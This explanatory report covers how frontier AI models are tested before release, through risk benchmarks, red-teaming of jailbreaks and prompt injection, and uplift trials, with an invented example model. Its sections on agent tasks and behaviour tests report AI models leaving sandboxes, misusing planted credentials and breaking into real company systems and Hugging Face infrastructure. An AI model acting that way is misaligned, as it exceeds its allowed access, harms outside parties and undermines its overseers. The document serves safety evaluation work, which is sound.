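# Red-teaming, risk benchmarks and uplift trials in decisions to release frontier AI models

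## What pre-release tests measure

Before a company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, it tests the model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. Most of this testing takes one of three forms. A risk benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs and situations that make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to keep the model and its users from causing harm. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who do not. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a report released with the model that also describes its safeguards.

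*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teams from Prussian war games of 1812, where red pieces represented the enemy, to the US National Security Agency's tests of classified systems in the 1980s. In 2022, research groups at DeepMind and Anthropic published studies of red-teaming on language models. From 2023 on, developers adopted policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

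Companies and governments now rely partly on pre-release tests for highly consequential decisions about releases, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A release team therefore needs to know what each test can rule out, as well as what it can detect.

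Model M is an invented example, and all figures given for it are made up. M writes code, answers scientific questions and uses tools such as a web browser. Its developer has nearly finished training it and would like to offer it to the public in two months. The release team needs to find out what M could do, whether it would do it, whether it would make a person more able to cause harm, and what good it would do.

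### Four questions and their instruments

To learn what M could do, the team runs a capability benchmark, which is a set of tasks from a dangerous field, or one close to it, scored for correct work. A harmless equivalent is 100 chess problems with one right move each. M's score is the number it solves, and anyone can give last year's model the same problems and compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments on how AI affects people, defines a benchmark evaluation as an assessment of model outputs against a fixed test set, typically automated and without human subjects. Such a test is easy to repeat, but a high score does not show that users will do better at a real task, since no user took part. The capability tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.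 In biology, OpenAI has separate groups of evaluations for the levels its policy calls "High" and "Critical".

A behaviour benchmark puts a model into fixed situations and scores what it does. It is separate from tests of capability and intent because a model may decline to do something it can do, or mislead its user without any detectable bad intent. For example, testers might give the model a broken search tool, ask it for today's train times, and check whether it reports the fault or makes the times up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a broken search tool among its tests of deceptive interaction with users, alongside tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and respects warnings.

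A fixed list of tests covers only the failures that somebody foresaw. Red-teaming also tests whether a model would do something harmful, but the testers adapt their approach as they go and try to make the model fail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people testing GPT-4o's speech functions found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted, a failure that probably nobody would have put on a checklist. Once red-teamers have found a failure, the developer can write an automated test for it and run it on every later model. Where testers count their attempts, they report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a response or action judged harmful. This rate measures how the model behaves under attack and is a poor guide to what a typical user will encounter. The Frontier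 Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* testing models under both intended use and attack, because ordinary use can also go wrong without malice.

None of this measures how much difference M makes to a person. A red-teamer may get the model to give a dangerous-looking answer that any search engine would also have supplied. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports for rarely including a baseline of what a motivated person could manage with ordinary web search. They want developers to measure harmful uplift, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

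*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations by McCaslin and colleagues, describes the common design of a harmful-uplift trial. One group can use AI tools, while a control group can use the basic internet but no AI. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so participants work on a proxy task, a safe task that uses similar skills.

The arithmetic is the same for any task, so take a harmless one. Suppose 80 people who have never repaired a bicycle try to straighten a buckled wheel. Of the 40 with only the internet, 10 succeed; of the 40 who also have Model M, 15 succeed. The success rates are 25% and 37.5%. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio of the two as the main measure, the uplift ratio:

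U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it = 37.5 ÷ 25 = 1.5

A U of 1 means people did equally well with and without the model, and a U below 1 means they did worse with it. These invented figures come from small groups, and a real trial would have to report how much such figures could vary by chance alone.

Answering the fourth question, what good M would do, requires a beneficial-uplift study, which makes the same comparison on legitimate work. The wheel repair is one example, and another is an experiment in which half of a group of programmers fix bugs with M and the other half without it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people who study human-AI collaboration have long measured how AI helps with writing and clinical decisions but have largely ignored malicious tasks. They doubt that the older results carry over to those tasks. A doctor using an AI system has a clear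 standard of success and works within the system's rules, whereas an attacker hides their purpose and looks for weaknesses. The worst case also matters more for safety than the average one.

### Two meanings of "uplift"

The meaning of "uplift" varies between fields and organisations. In safety research it usually means added ability that might create or increase a risk, often in connection with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In research on work and productivity it means any measurable gain in human performance from access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* shows that leading organisations also differ. RAND, a US research institute, uses the broad sense. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ties uplift studies to real-world harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. Anthropic similarly focuses on weapons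 but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used the term, and applied it to changes between versions of a model rather than to human performance. The comparison uses documents from 2024 and 2025, so companies may have changed their usage since.

A figure such as "uplift of 1.5" could be a sales argument or a warning. For a task such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, it could be both, because the skill helps vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Readers can't interpret the figure without knowing the task, who performed it and what the result was compared with.

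The framework also advises against "uplift" as a primary label because the word presupposes an improvement, while AI access can also leave performance unchanged or reduce it. It recommends "treatment effect", which implies no direction. The objection is fair, but safety policies and system cards widely use "uplift", and the word causes little confusion if it stands for a change in either direction and a qualifier names the kind of task. Harmful uplift is then uplift on tasks that help cause harm, measured against tools that are already public, and beneficial uplift is uplift on legitimate work, such as research, programming or cyber defence.

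### Why testers need several versions of one model

Suppose the finished Model M answers 4 of 100 hard laboratory questions correctly and refuses 90. M may be unable to answer most of them, or its refusal training may be blocking correct answers. To find out which, developers make a "helpful-only" version, a variant of the model without the training that teaches it to refuse. If this version answers 55 of the same questions correctly, the safeguards caused the low score, and the team has to assess how well they resist attempts to bypass them.

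Anthropic reported both capability and refusal results for its model Claude Opus 5 on an evaluation of harmful influence campaigns. The helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an operation autonomously, and the fully trained model continued to refuse. The first finding is more robust because an attacker who gets past the refusals gains little if the model lacks the ability, at least until someone gets more out of the model than Anthropic's testers did.

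Each version answers some questions and leaves others open:

| Version under test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, a copy saved during training | Which abilities are emerging, while there is time to prepare safeguards | How capable the finished model will be |
| Helpful-only version | What the model can do when refusals do not get in the way | Whether a member of the public could reach that ability |
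| Trained model with outside filters switched off | Whether the model itself refuses | How well the filters work |
| Final product with all safeguards on | What users and attackers will meet | Whether a low score comes from inability or from a safeguard |

Early versions of a model, which have not yet had their later training, tend to be harder to use and less helpful, as Ahmad and colleagues note. Testing one can therefore understate what the finished model will do. Some findings from early versions also go out of date before anyone can act on them. The full set of policies, filters and response procedures is in place only once the product is released and people are already using it.

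SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why the third row of the table is there. OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent group that evaluates biological risk, the same underlying checkpoint in several configurations: one with the biological filters around the model disabled, one with no biological safeguards at all, and some with the full safeguards of the public product. With full safeguards, the model refused every request in a benchmark on evading screening. With only the outside filters disabled, an early variant rarely refused. The filters had therefore been responsible for nearly all the protection on that task, which tests of the finished product alone would not have revealed. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request without the filters.

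Test results for a model without safeguards can be mistaken for a description of the public product. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The institute warns that the results, which concern what the models could do, do not reflect performance in public deployment. It is also a mistake to cite a product's refusals as proof that the model lacks the skill.

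### The order of a test campaign

A red-teaming campaign begins with a threat model, a written account of who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. The developer's own staff usually make the first choices about what to test, because they know the early results and expect certain abilities to improve. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

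The developer runs automated benchmarks on successive checkpoints during training. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, testing several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. In the model's system card, Anthropic treats these repeated evaluations as part of the release decision process.

Next, the company's employees start to use the model, often well before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, separates three stages: research, with the model contained in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment); internal deployment, with close monitoring and tests of the model's alignment; and external deployment. A model can do harm before its public release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that during internal testing in 2026, OpenAI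 models got around restrictions on internet access and compromised the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some tests therefore have to come before internal use, and a testing campaign planned only around the public launch date starts them too late.

Once a model is reasonably complete, the developer brings in outside red-teamers, including scientists, security specialists and people who know a particular region or language. Majumdar and colleagues think this is already late. They argue that red-teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and that a company gives up most of that value if it attacks only what it has already built. Their criticism is strongest for decisions such as which tools a model should have, and weaker for faults like GPT-4o's voice imitation, which nobody can find before there is a model to talk to.

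Uplift trials are the hardest tests to fit into a release schedule. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that large studies with human subjects can take months to plan, run and analyse. A team with two months, like the one responsible for M, would probably have to start its trial on an earlier version of the model or rely on a trial of a previous model.

Independent evaluators and government institutes tend to join pre-release testing near the end, and they work fast. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received the updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first got access and 11 days after it received the launch candidates. The evaluation still led to a change in the model. Governments can also press for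 more time. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow capability assessments, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026.

Developers control most pre-release testing. Much of it stays inside the companies, according to Business Standard's November 2026 overview, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, which provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for it "when available and feasible". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is firmer and requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators take part.

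Outsiders have mostly sent requests to the model and read its answers through an interface, without seeing the developer's internal systems. The first exception came in March 2026, when one employee of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

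## Running risk benchmarks

The meaning of a risk benchmark's percentage score depends mostly on what happens before the model answers any questions. For example, the developer of Model M (whose figures are again invented) tests it on 200 questions to find out whether it can troubleshoot biology experiments as well as a trained scientist.

### From a claim to a score

The developer first writes down the claim that the score must support. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework from researchers at MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech, borrows the terms "criterion" and "construct" from psychological testing. Testers can observe a criterion directly, such as M's accuracy on questions of this type, but can only infer a construct, such as skill in the laboratory. The same 200 answers can be good evidence about the criterion but weak evidence about the construct, and it is easy to treat evidence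 about the first as evidence about the second.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which draws on the company's own testing, likewise recommends deciding what question to answer before designing the test. Business Standard reports that Anthropic also distinguishes observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether a particular change altered the behaviour. "M scores 65%" is an observation. To claim that a new round of training lowered M's score, the developer would have to test M with and without that training.

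The next step is to write tasks or choose an existing benchmark. An existing benchmark allows comparison with older models, but M may have been trained on its questions. Anthropic wants subject specialists to supply realistic situations and decide what a good answer looks like, and measurement specialists to decide how to sample and score. In a checklist, Anthropic also warns against testing a model through its API if the claim is about a consumer chatbot.

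A score also needs a human baseline, which depends heavily on who the experts are and how the developer combines their answers. OpenAI gave 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 42% for the median expert and 54% for the experts' consensus, so a model that scored 48% would be above one baseline and below the other.

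Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A model might score 45% if it has to answer at once and 65% if it has a search tool and time to reason. When the ability is dangerous, the higher score matters because a patient attacker could give the model the same tool and time.

Testers run the questions several times because a model's answers vary. If M gets 127, 130 and 133 right in three runs, its average is 130 of 200, or 65%. Repeated runs average out M's inconsistency, but another 200 questions on the same subject might have been easier or harder. The usual estimate of that uncertainty starts from the standard error of a proportion:

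√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.034

The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 6.6 percentage points here, so it runs from about 58% to 72%. The developer would need 800 questions to halve its width. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one protocol carry less information than ten about different protocols, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives when a test has many groups of related questions.

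The baseline is uncertain too. If 20 scientists answered ten questions each and got 100 of the 200 right, the interval for their score runs from about 43% to 57%. M probably does score higher than the scientists, but its 15-point lead could be anything from about 5 to 25 points.

A score of zero also has a margin of error. If M gives no harmful answers in 200 independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a product that receives a million similar requests would give about 15,000 harmful answers.

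### Knowledge tests

The simplest risk benchmarks test whether a model can correctly answer questions about a dangerous field. One example is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions released in 2024. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, names it as one of the benchmarks that evaluators developed to test what chatbots know about chemistry and biology. WMDP is now mostly of historical interest. Newer biology tests put more weight on practical judgement, such as working out why an experiment failed.

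SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

Models have since moved further ahead. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of that OpenAI model with the external biological filters disabled. The launch candidate scored higher on three benchmarks than any model SecureBio had previously tested. SecureBio also reports a record VCT score for another pre-release model, which it ran at a very high reasoning setting. Passing the expert baseline on VCT no longer singles out the most capable models, because weaker models have reached expert level too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers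 an open model from Meta that did no better on VCT than other open models but was still roughly level with the human experts.

The baseline depends on the version of the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card gives an average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, nearly double the 22.1% for VCT. The two sets cover the same kind of troubleshooting, and the gap probably comes from differences in the questions, the scoring or the people tested. A model that scored 35% would be above expert level by the VCT baseline but below it by the model card's.

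Refusals also distort these scores. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some biology sets but did very well on those they answered. Testers can correct for this by leaving out the refused questions. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right, its raw score is 30% and its corrected score is 75%. But the model may have refused the hardest or most dangerous questions, in which case 75% is too high. Testing the helpful-only version would give a more accurate score.

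### Agent tasks

Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and score what it gets done over many steps, because a model that knows how an attack works can't necessarily carry it out. These tasks are easier to set up in cybersecurity than in biology, because the tester can build a real computer system and let the model attack it.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its product safeguards on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI models have also improved quickly on easier tasks. They could complete 9% of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later.

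A single flaw is still a small part of an attack on an organisation. The institute's simulated company networks come closer to a full attack, because the model has to get from one stage to the next and an early mistake can end the attempt. A model that completes nine of ten stages in every run but never the last scores 0% if only finished attacks count and 90% if each stage counts. The first score is better for judging what the model can do alone, and the second for judging how much a skilled human partner would have left to do.

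Even a realistic simulation leaves out some of what protects real companies, such as staff who notice an intruder and respond. Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model dangerous because of its cyber skills. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, sceptics argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming reading of the scores, but weaker evidence that the skill is harmless, because safeguards or attackers' slow adoption of the model could also explain why no catastrophe occurred.

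Tests of AI agents can themselves do damage. In 2026, three Claude models got into the systems of three real companies during cyber tests, after a configuration error by Anthropic's testing partner Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, cyber evaluations are especially prone to this because they reward a model for persistence and for working around obstacles, and because testers run them thousands of times. Anthropic now requires a hardened sandbox for these evaluations by default. It also temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

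### Behaviour tests

Developers have had many behaviour tests to choose from and have chosen different ones. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. A more recent attempt at a common measure, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), introduces an index of five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open models on local machines with no separate safety filter. An attacker would encounter the models in the same way, but the ranking therefore compares products and not just models.

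Scale AI, which red-teams models for AI developers, tested six models on cyber misuse in September 2026 (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). People wrote 1,849 single-message prompts covering eight kinds of attacker ability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16%, and the two best each did so for under 1%, or at most 18 prompts.

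Scale's scoring method rates the request and the response separately. Graders first judge what the user asked for from the prompt alone, because seeing a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then judge what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. Someone given working attack code only has to direct it at a target, but someone given an explanation of the attack must also write the code. The two scores together determine the severity. A working scanner for software flaws is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. Scale calls the second score "capability uplift", but graders estimate it by reading the text, without measuring what a person could do with the answer.

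The published percentages come from a cruder method than this one. An AI judge marked a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on, so the 44% may mix minor findings with critical ones. The prompts were also single messages, although Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring whole conversations because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Red-teaming covers attackers who try again after a refusal.

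Siren, a test that Anthropic published in November 2026, shows how much a behaviour score can depend on the definition of failure. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful just outside, such as a password, a file or an imitation web service. The test used 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some tasks were impossible to finish without leaving the sandbox. The messages urged the model to search thoroughly or stressed the urgency, but none gave it permission to leave.

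Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) lists what Siren records: whether the model looked or tried to reach outside, whether it used the bait, and whether it used it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use and worries about it most. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives the fullest figures. For the four most recent models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) they are:

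| What counts as failure | Conditions | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside the sandbox | Rules not stated | 21–32% |
| Reaching outside the sandbox | Sandbox described and six rules stated | About 2% or less |
| Misaligned use of the bait | Rules not stated | 0.6–1.6% |
| Misaligned use of the bait | Rules stated, a tool for reporting flaws, and a filter on commands | 0% |

Anthropic could truthfully describe the same models as failing in almost a third of cases or in none. The right figure to use depends on the decision. A team deciding how strong to make a sandbox should look at the first row, because a model that reads private data outside the sandbox may already have done harm. The rate of misaligned use is a better measure of whether the model will override a limit it understands. The figures with stated rules apply only to customers who state them, and many probably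 won't.

Older models did worse on the strictest measure, with Mythos 5.1 misusing the bait in 12.7% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. Stating the rules helped Mythos 5 much less, and it still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of cases. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement in newer models to training against crossing boundaries but can't fully explain it. The models often suspected a test. Sonnet 5.5 did so most, raising the possibility in 67% of scenarios. The researchers don't know whether this suspicion made the models more careful.

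The results in the last row of the table are probably too favorable, because Anthropic tuned the command filter on episodes from Siren itself and the filter may miss unfamiliar ones. With the extra measures, two models also completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks they could have finished inside the sandbox. Siren's rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often Claude leaves a sandbox in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt it to leave. Anthropic now uses the rates in release decisions.

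### How scores go wrong

Once models reach the top score on a test, it is no longer useful for comparing them, a problem known as saturation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so its successor can't score higher even if it is more dangerous, and developers need harder tasks to measure the difference. Saturation matters less when a decision depends only on whether the model has passed a fixed level.

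Leaked questions, known as contamination, make any score hard to trust. A model may have seen the questions and answers in training. OpenAI worried that exposure to old software flaws had affected its cyber results, so it built a new version of ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months. A model with a web browser can also find the answers during the test, so OpenAI blocked certain websites during its virology test, ran a program to flag signs of cheating and checked every flagged run by hand. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. With the leaks removed, the model still solved eight of the 11, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

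If the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge leak into a model's training data, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If a behaviour test leaks, the model looks safer than it is, because it may have learned the right responses to those particular prompts. A leaked behaviour test is therefore the more serious problem for a release decision.

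Some answer keys contain mistakes. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) points to mislabelled and unanswerable questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. If ten of M's 200 questions had wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%. This hardly matters for a model that scores 30%, but when a model scores near the top, most of its remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key.

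Open-ended answers can't be marked against a simple key, and human experts are too slow and expensive to read thousands of them, so developers increasingly use another AI model as the grader. Anthropic warns that AI graders can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers and prefer models from their own developer. A grader may pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper, argues that researchers adopted AI graders widely before anyone had properly tested them. In TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark for judging proposals for AI safety research, the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. That figure doesn't carry over to risk benchmarks, because judging a research proposal is a different task from spotting a dangerous answer, but it is a good reason to check the AI graders used in them.

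Small grading errors matter most when scores are low. If the judge in Scale's test wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, a model with no violations would appear to have 37 violations. The results under 1% are therefore only as reliable as the judge's grading of those models. A gap as large as the one between 44% and 16% would remain despite a fair amount of error.

To check a grader, Anthropic recommends comparing its ratings with those of human experts and publishing the rate of agreement. It also suggests grading with a different model from the one under test and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. But the experts may disagree with each other. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators collect several human ratings for each answer and reduce them to one correct label. If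 three of five experts call an answer harmful, the label is "harmful", and a grader that says "harmless" is marked wrong even though two experts agree with it. A developer can avoid this by keeping all five ratings, or by writing clearer rules for what counts as harm.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the grading problem but reward guessing. If each question has four options, and M can answer a share k of them and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. A score of 65% then means that M can answer about 53% without guessing, and the experts' 50% means that they can answer about 33%. Some biology tests make guessing less effective by requiring the test-taker to select every correct statement on a list. With five statements, a random guess has about one chance in 32 of being right. The order of the options can also change the result. Scientists and attackers don't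 choose from a list of answers in practice, so open-ended questions are usually the better test of practical skill, as long as the grading is sound.

Most behaviour tests send one message and score one reply, but people tend to extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. Its example is a romance scam that the user presents as help for a widowed relative, in which the questions look innocent individually but not together. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Refusal is also a poor measure of success on some subjects, because a model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly without helping people who need it.

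### Safetywashing

A safety benchmark may largely measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score based on its results on general benchmarks, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A correlation near 1 means that models rank almost the same on safety as on capability, and one near 0 means that the two are unrelated. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, while others, such as some tests of bias, did not. A company could therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, hence the paper's title. The paper calls for safety benchmarks that don't simply rise with capability.

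A model that gives the wrong drug dose less often because it knows more medicine is still safer for its users. A release team mostly needs to know how the model behaves, not why it improved. The criticism is much stronger when a company claims that its safety research is working. It also matters for forecasts, because a correlation across today's models may not hold for a later, more capable model that uses its abilities to deceive.

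Scores on VCT, a test of dangerous knowledge, tend to rise as models improve in general, and a higher score means more risk. A single "safety score" that averages such results with tests of truthfulness, where a higher score is better, would be hard to interpret.

To check whether a safety score only reflects general capability, evaluators can plot one against the other, as Artificial Analysis does for its index and, separately, for the refusal rate. Siren suggests that some behaviour tests would pass this check, because capability alone doesn't explain its results. Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models, and the much larger Mythos 5.2 both misused the bait in less than 2% of scenarios, while Mythos 5 did so in more than a quarter.

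### Reading Model M's 65%

M scored 58% to 72% and the experts scored 50%, so M's developer can't argue that M lacks the skill to be much help to an attacker. Better grading or a cleaner set of questions might change M's score by a few points, but probably wouldn't bring it below the experts' score.

A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A person with good advice still needs materials, practical skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that static benchmarks don't measure harmful uplift. How well a benchmark score predicts that uplift is a separate question.

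A low score is stronger evidence against danger than a high score is for it, because a harmful project needs many abilities at once. If M had scored 30% after serious elicitation, it would probably lack one of them, and the developer could reasonably argue that M could not carry out such a project alone. M's score of 65% shows only that it may have that ability; it could still lack others. The developer can add safeguards as though the danger were real, or run an uplift trial to measure what people accomplish with M.

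## Running a red-team exercise

M scored 65% on biology questions, so its developer will have to rely on safeguards, and the release team needs to know how hard they are to bypass. The team therefore plans a red-team exercise. The figures for the exercise, like the rest of M's figures, are invented.

### Attacker and target

The team first decides what kind of attack to test. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something it is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for an innocent user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government testing institutes, name emails, documents and code repositories as places where such instructions can be hidden. M browses the web, so it is exposed to both. The two attacks need separate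 exercises because the attacker, the harm and the safeguards are different.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing down three things before the exercise starts: which responses count as a success for the attacker, what range of harmful goals the test requests represent, and what conditions the attacker works under. For the jailbreak exercise, M's team writes that an attempt succeeds if a biologist judges that the answer would save a novice real work. The 30 test requests represent the troubleshooting steps in the threat model. The attacker has an ordinary paid account and no inside knowledge.

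A fixed list of 30 requests gives everyone the same target, so the team can repeat the exercise after a repair and see whether anything changed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 this way, using a set of malicious cyber requests from OpenAI. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a whole class of requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, they found one that worked on every request in the set, including in longer tasks where the model used tools.

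Open exploration, in which testers follow up anything odd, suits the early weeks, when there is still time to act on what they find. It can reveal surprises that testers with a fixed target would miss, such as GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices. A fixed target is more useful just before a release, when the question is whether a particular safeguard holds.

### Version and access

The right version of a model to attack depends on which safeguards the team is measuring. In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, for everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states which of the two each evaluation used. Outside evaluators may receive a version trained against harmful behaviour, a version without that training, or both. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the filters that protect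 the public product.

M's team first attacks the model without its outer filters, in case a filter fails later, and then attacks the finished product.

The developer also has to decide whether to exempt testers' accounts from safeguards that respond to the person more than to the message. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra to refuse more when it marks a user as potentially high-risk. If testers are exempt from such marking, they will find the model easier to break than a persistent attacker would. If they aren't, they may spend much of their time on a stricter model than most customers use. It is probably worth doing some of the testing each way.

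Testers can also receive information that an outsider would lack. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, says it showed competitors in one challenge the models' standing instructions, their written reasoning and the criteria for judging an attack. This makes attacks unrealistically easy in one respect, but real attackers aren't limited to the days or weeks that testers have. An evaluator working inside a company, like the METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system, can learn even more.

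### Who attacks

A biologist can recognise a dangerous answer but may not know how to get one from a model that refuses. People who are good at jailbreaks often can't tell whether an answer is dangerous, and may report confident-sounding nonsense as a serious break. M's team therefore pairs the two kinds of tester. For biology and chemistry, it also has to vet them, since a successful test may produce information that nobody should circulate.

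Thousands of strangers are hard to vet, but they bring variety. In a challenge covered by Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people attacked 26 models between 16 and 27 November 2026. They sent 5.7 million messages and produced 157,308 breaks. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, broke a model, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. A large crowd therefore partly serves to find the few people who are very good at this. A developer that hired ten of the participants at random might get two or three who could break a model, and perhaps none of the best.

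Crowds seem particularly suited to testing for prompt injection, because testers can try to steal made-up data from a made-up company. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least some of the time, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

Programs cost less than human testers and are better suited to repetitive work. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to test its models and to generate attacks for training them. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an announcement from a non-profit research group, describes a test that gives a clearer idea of how much such programs still need human help. FAR.AI collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. For each of four leading models, its software combined these techniques at random into 1,000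 attacks, and experts guided the composition of another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons.

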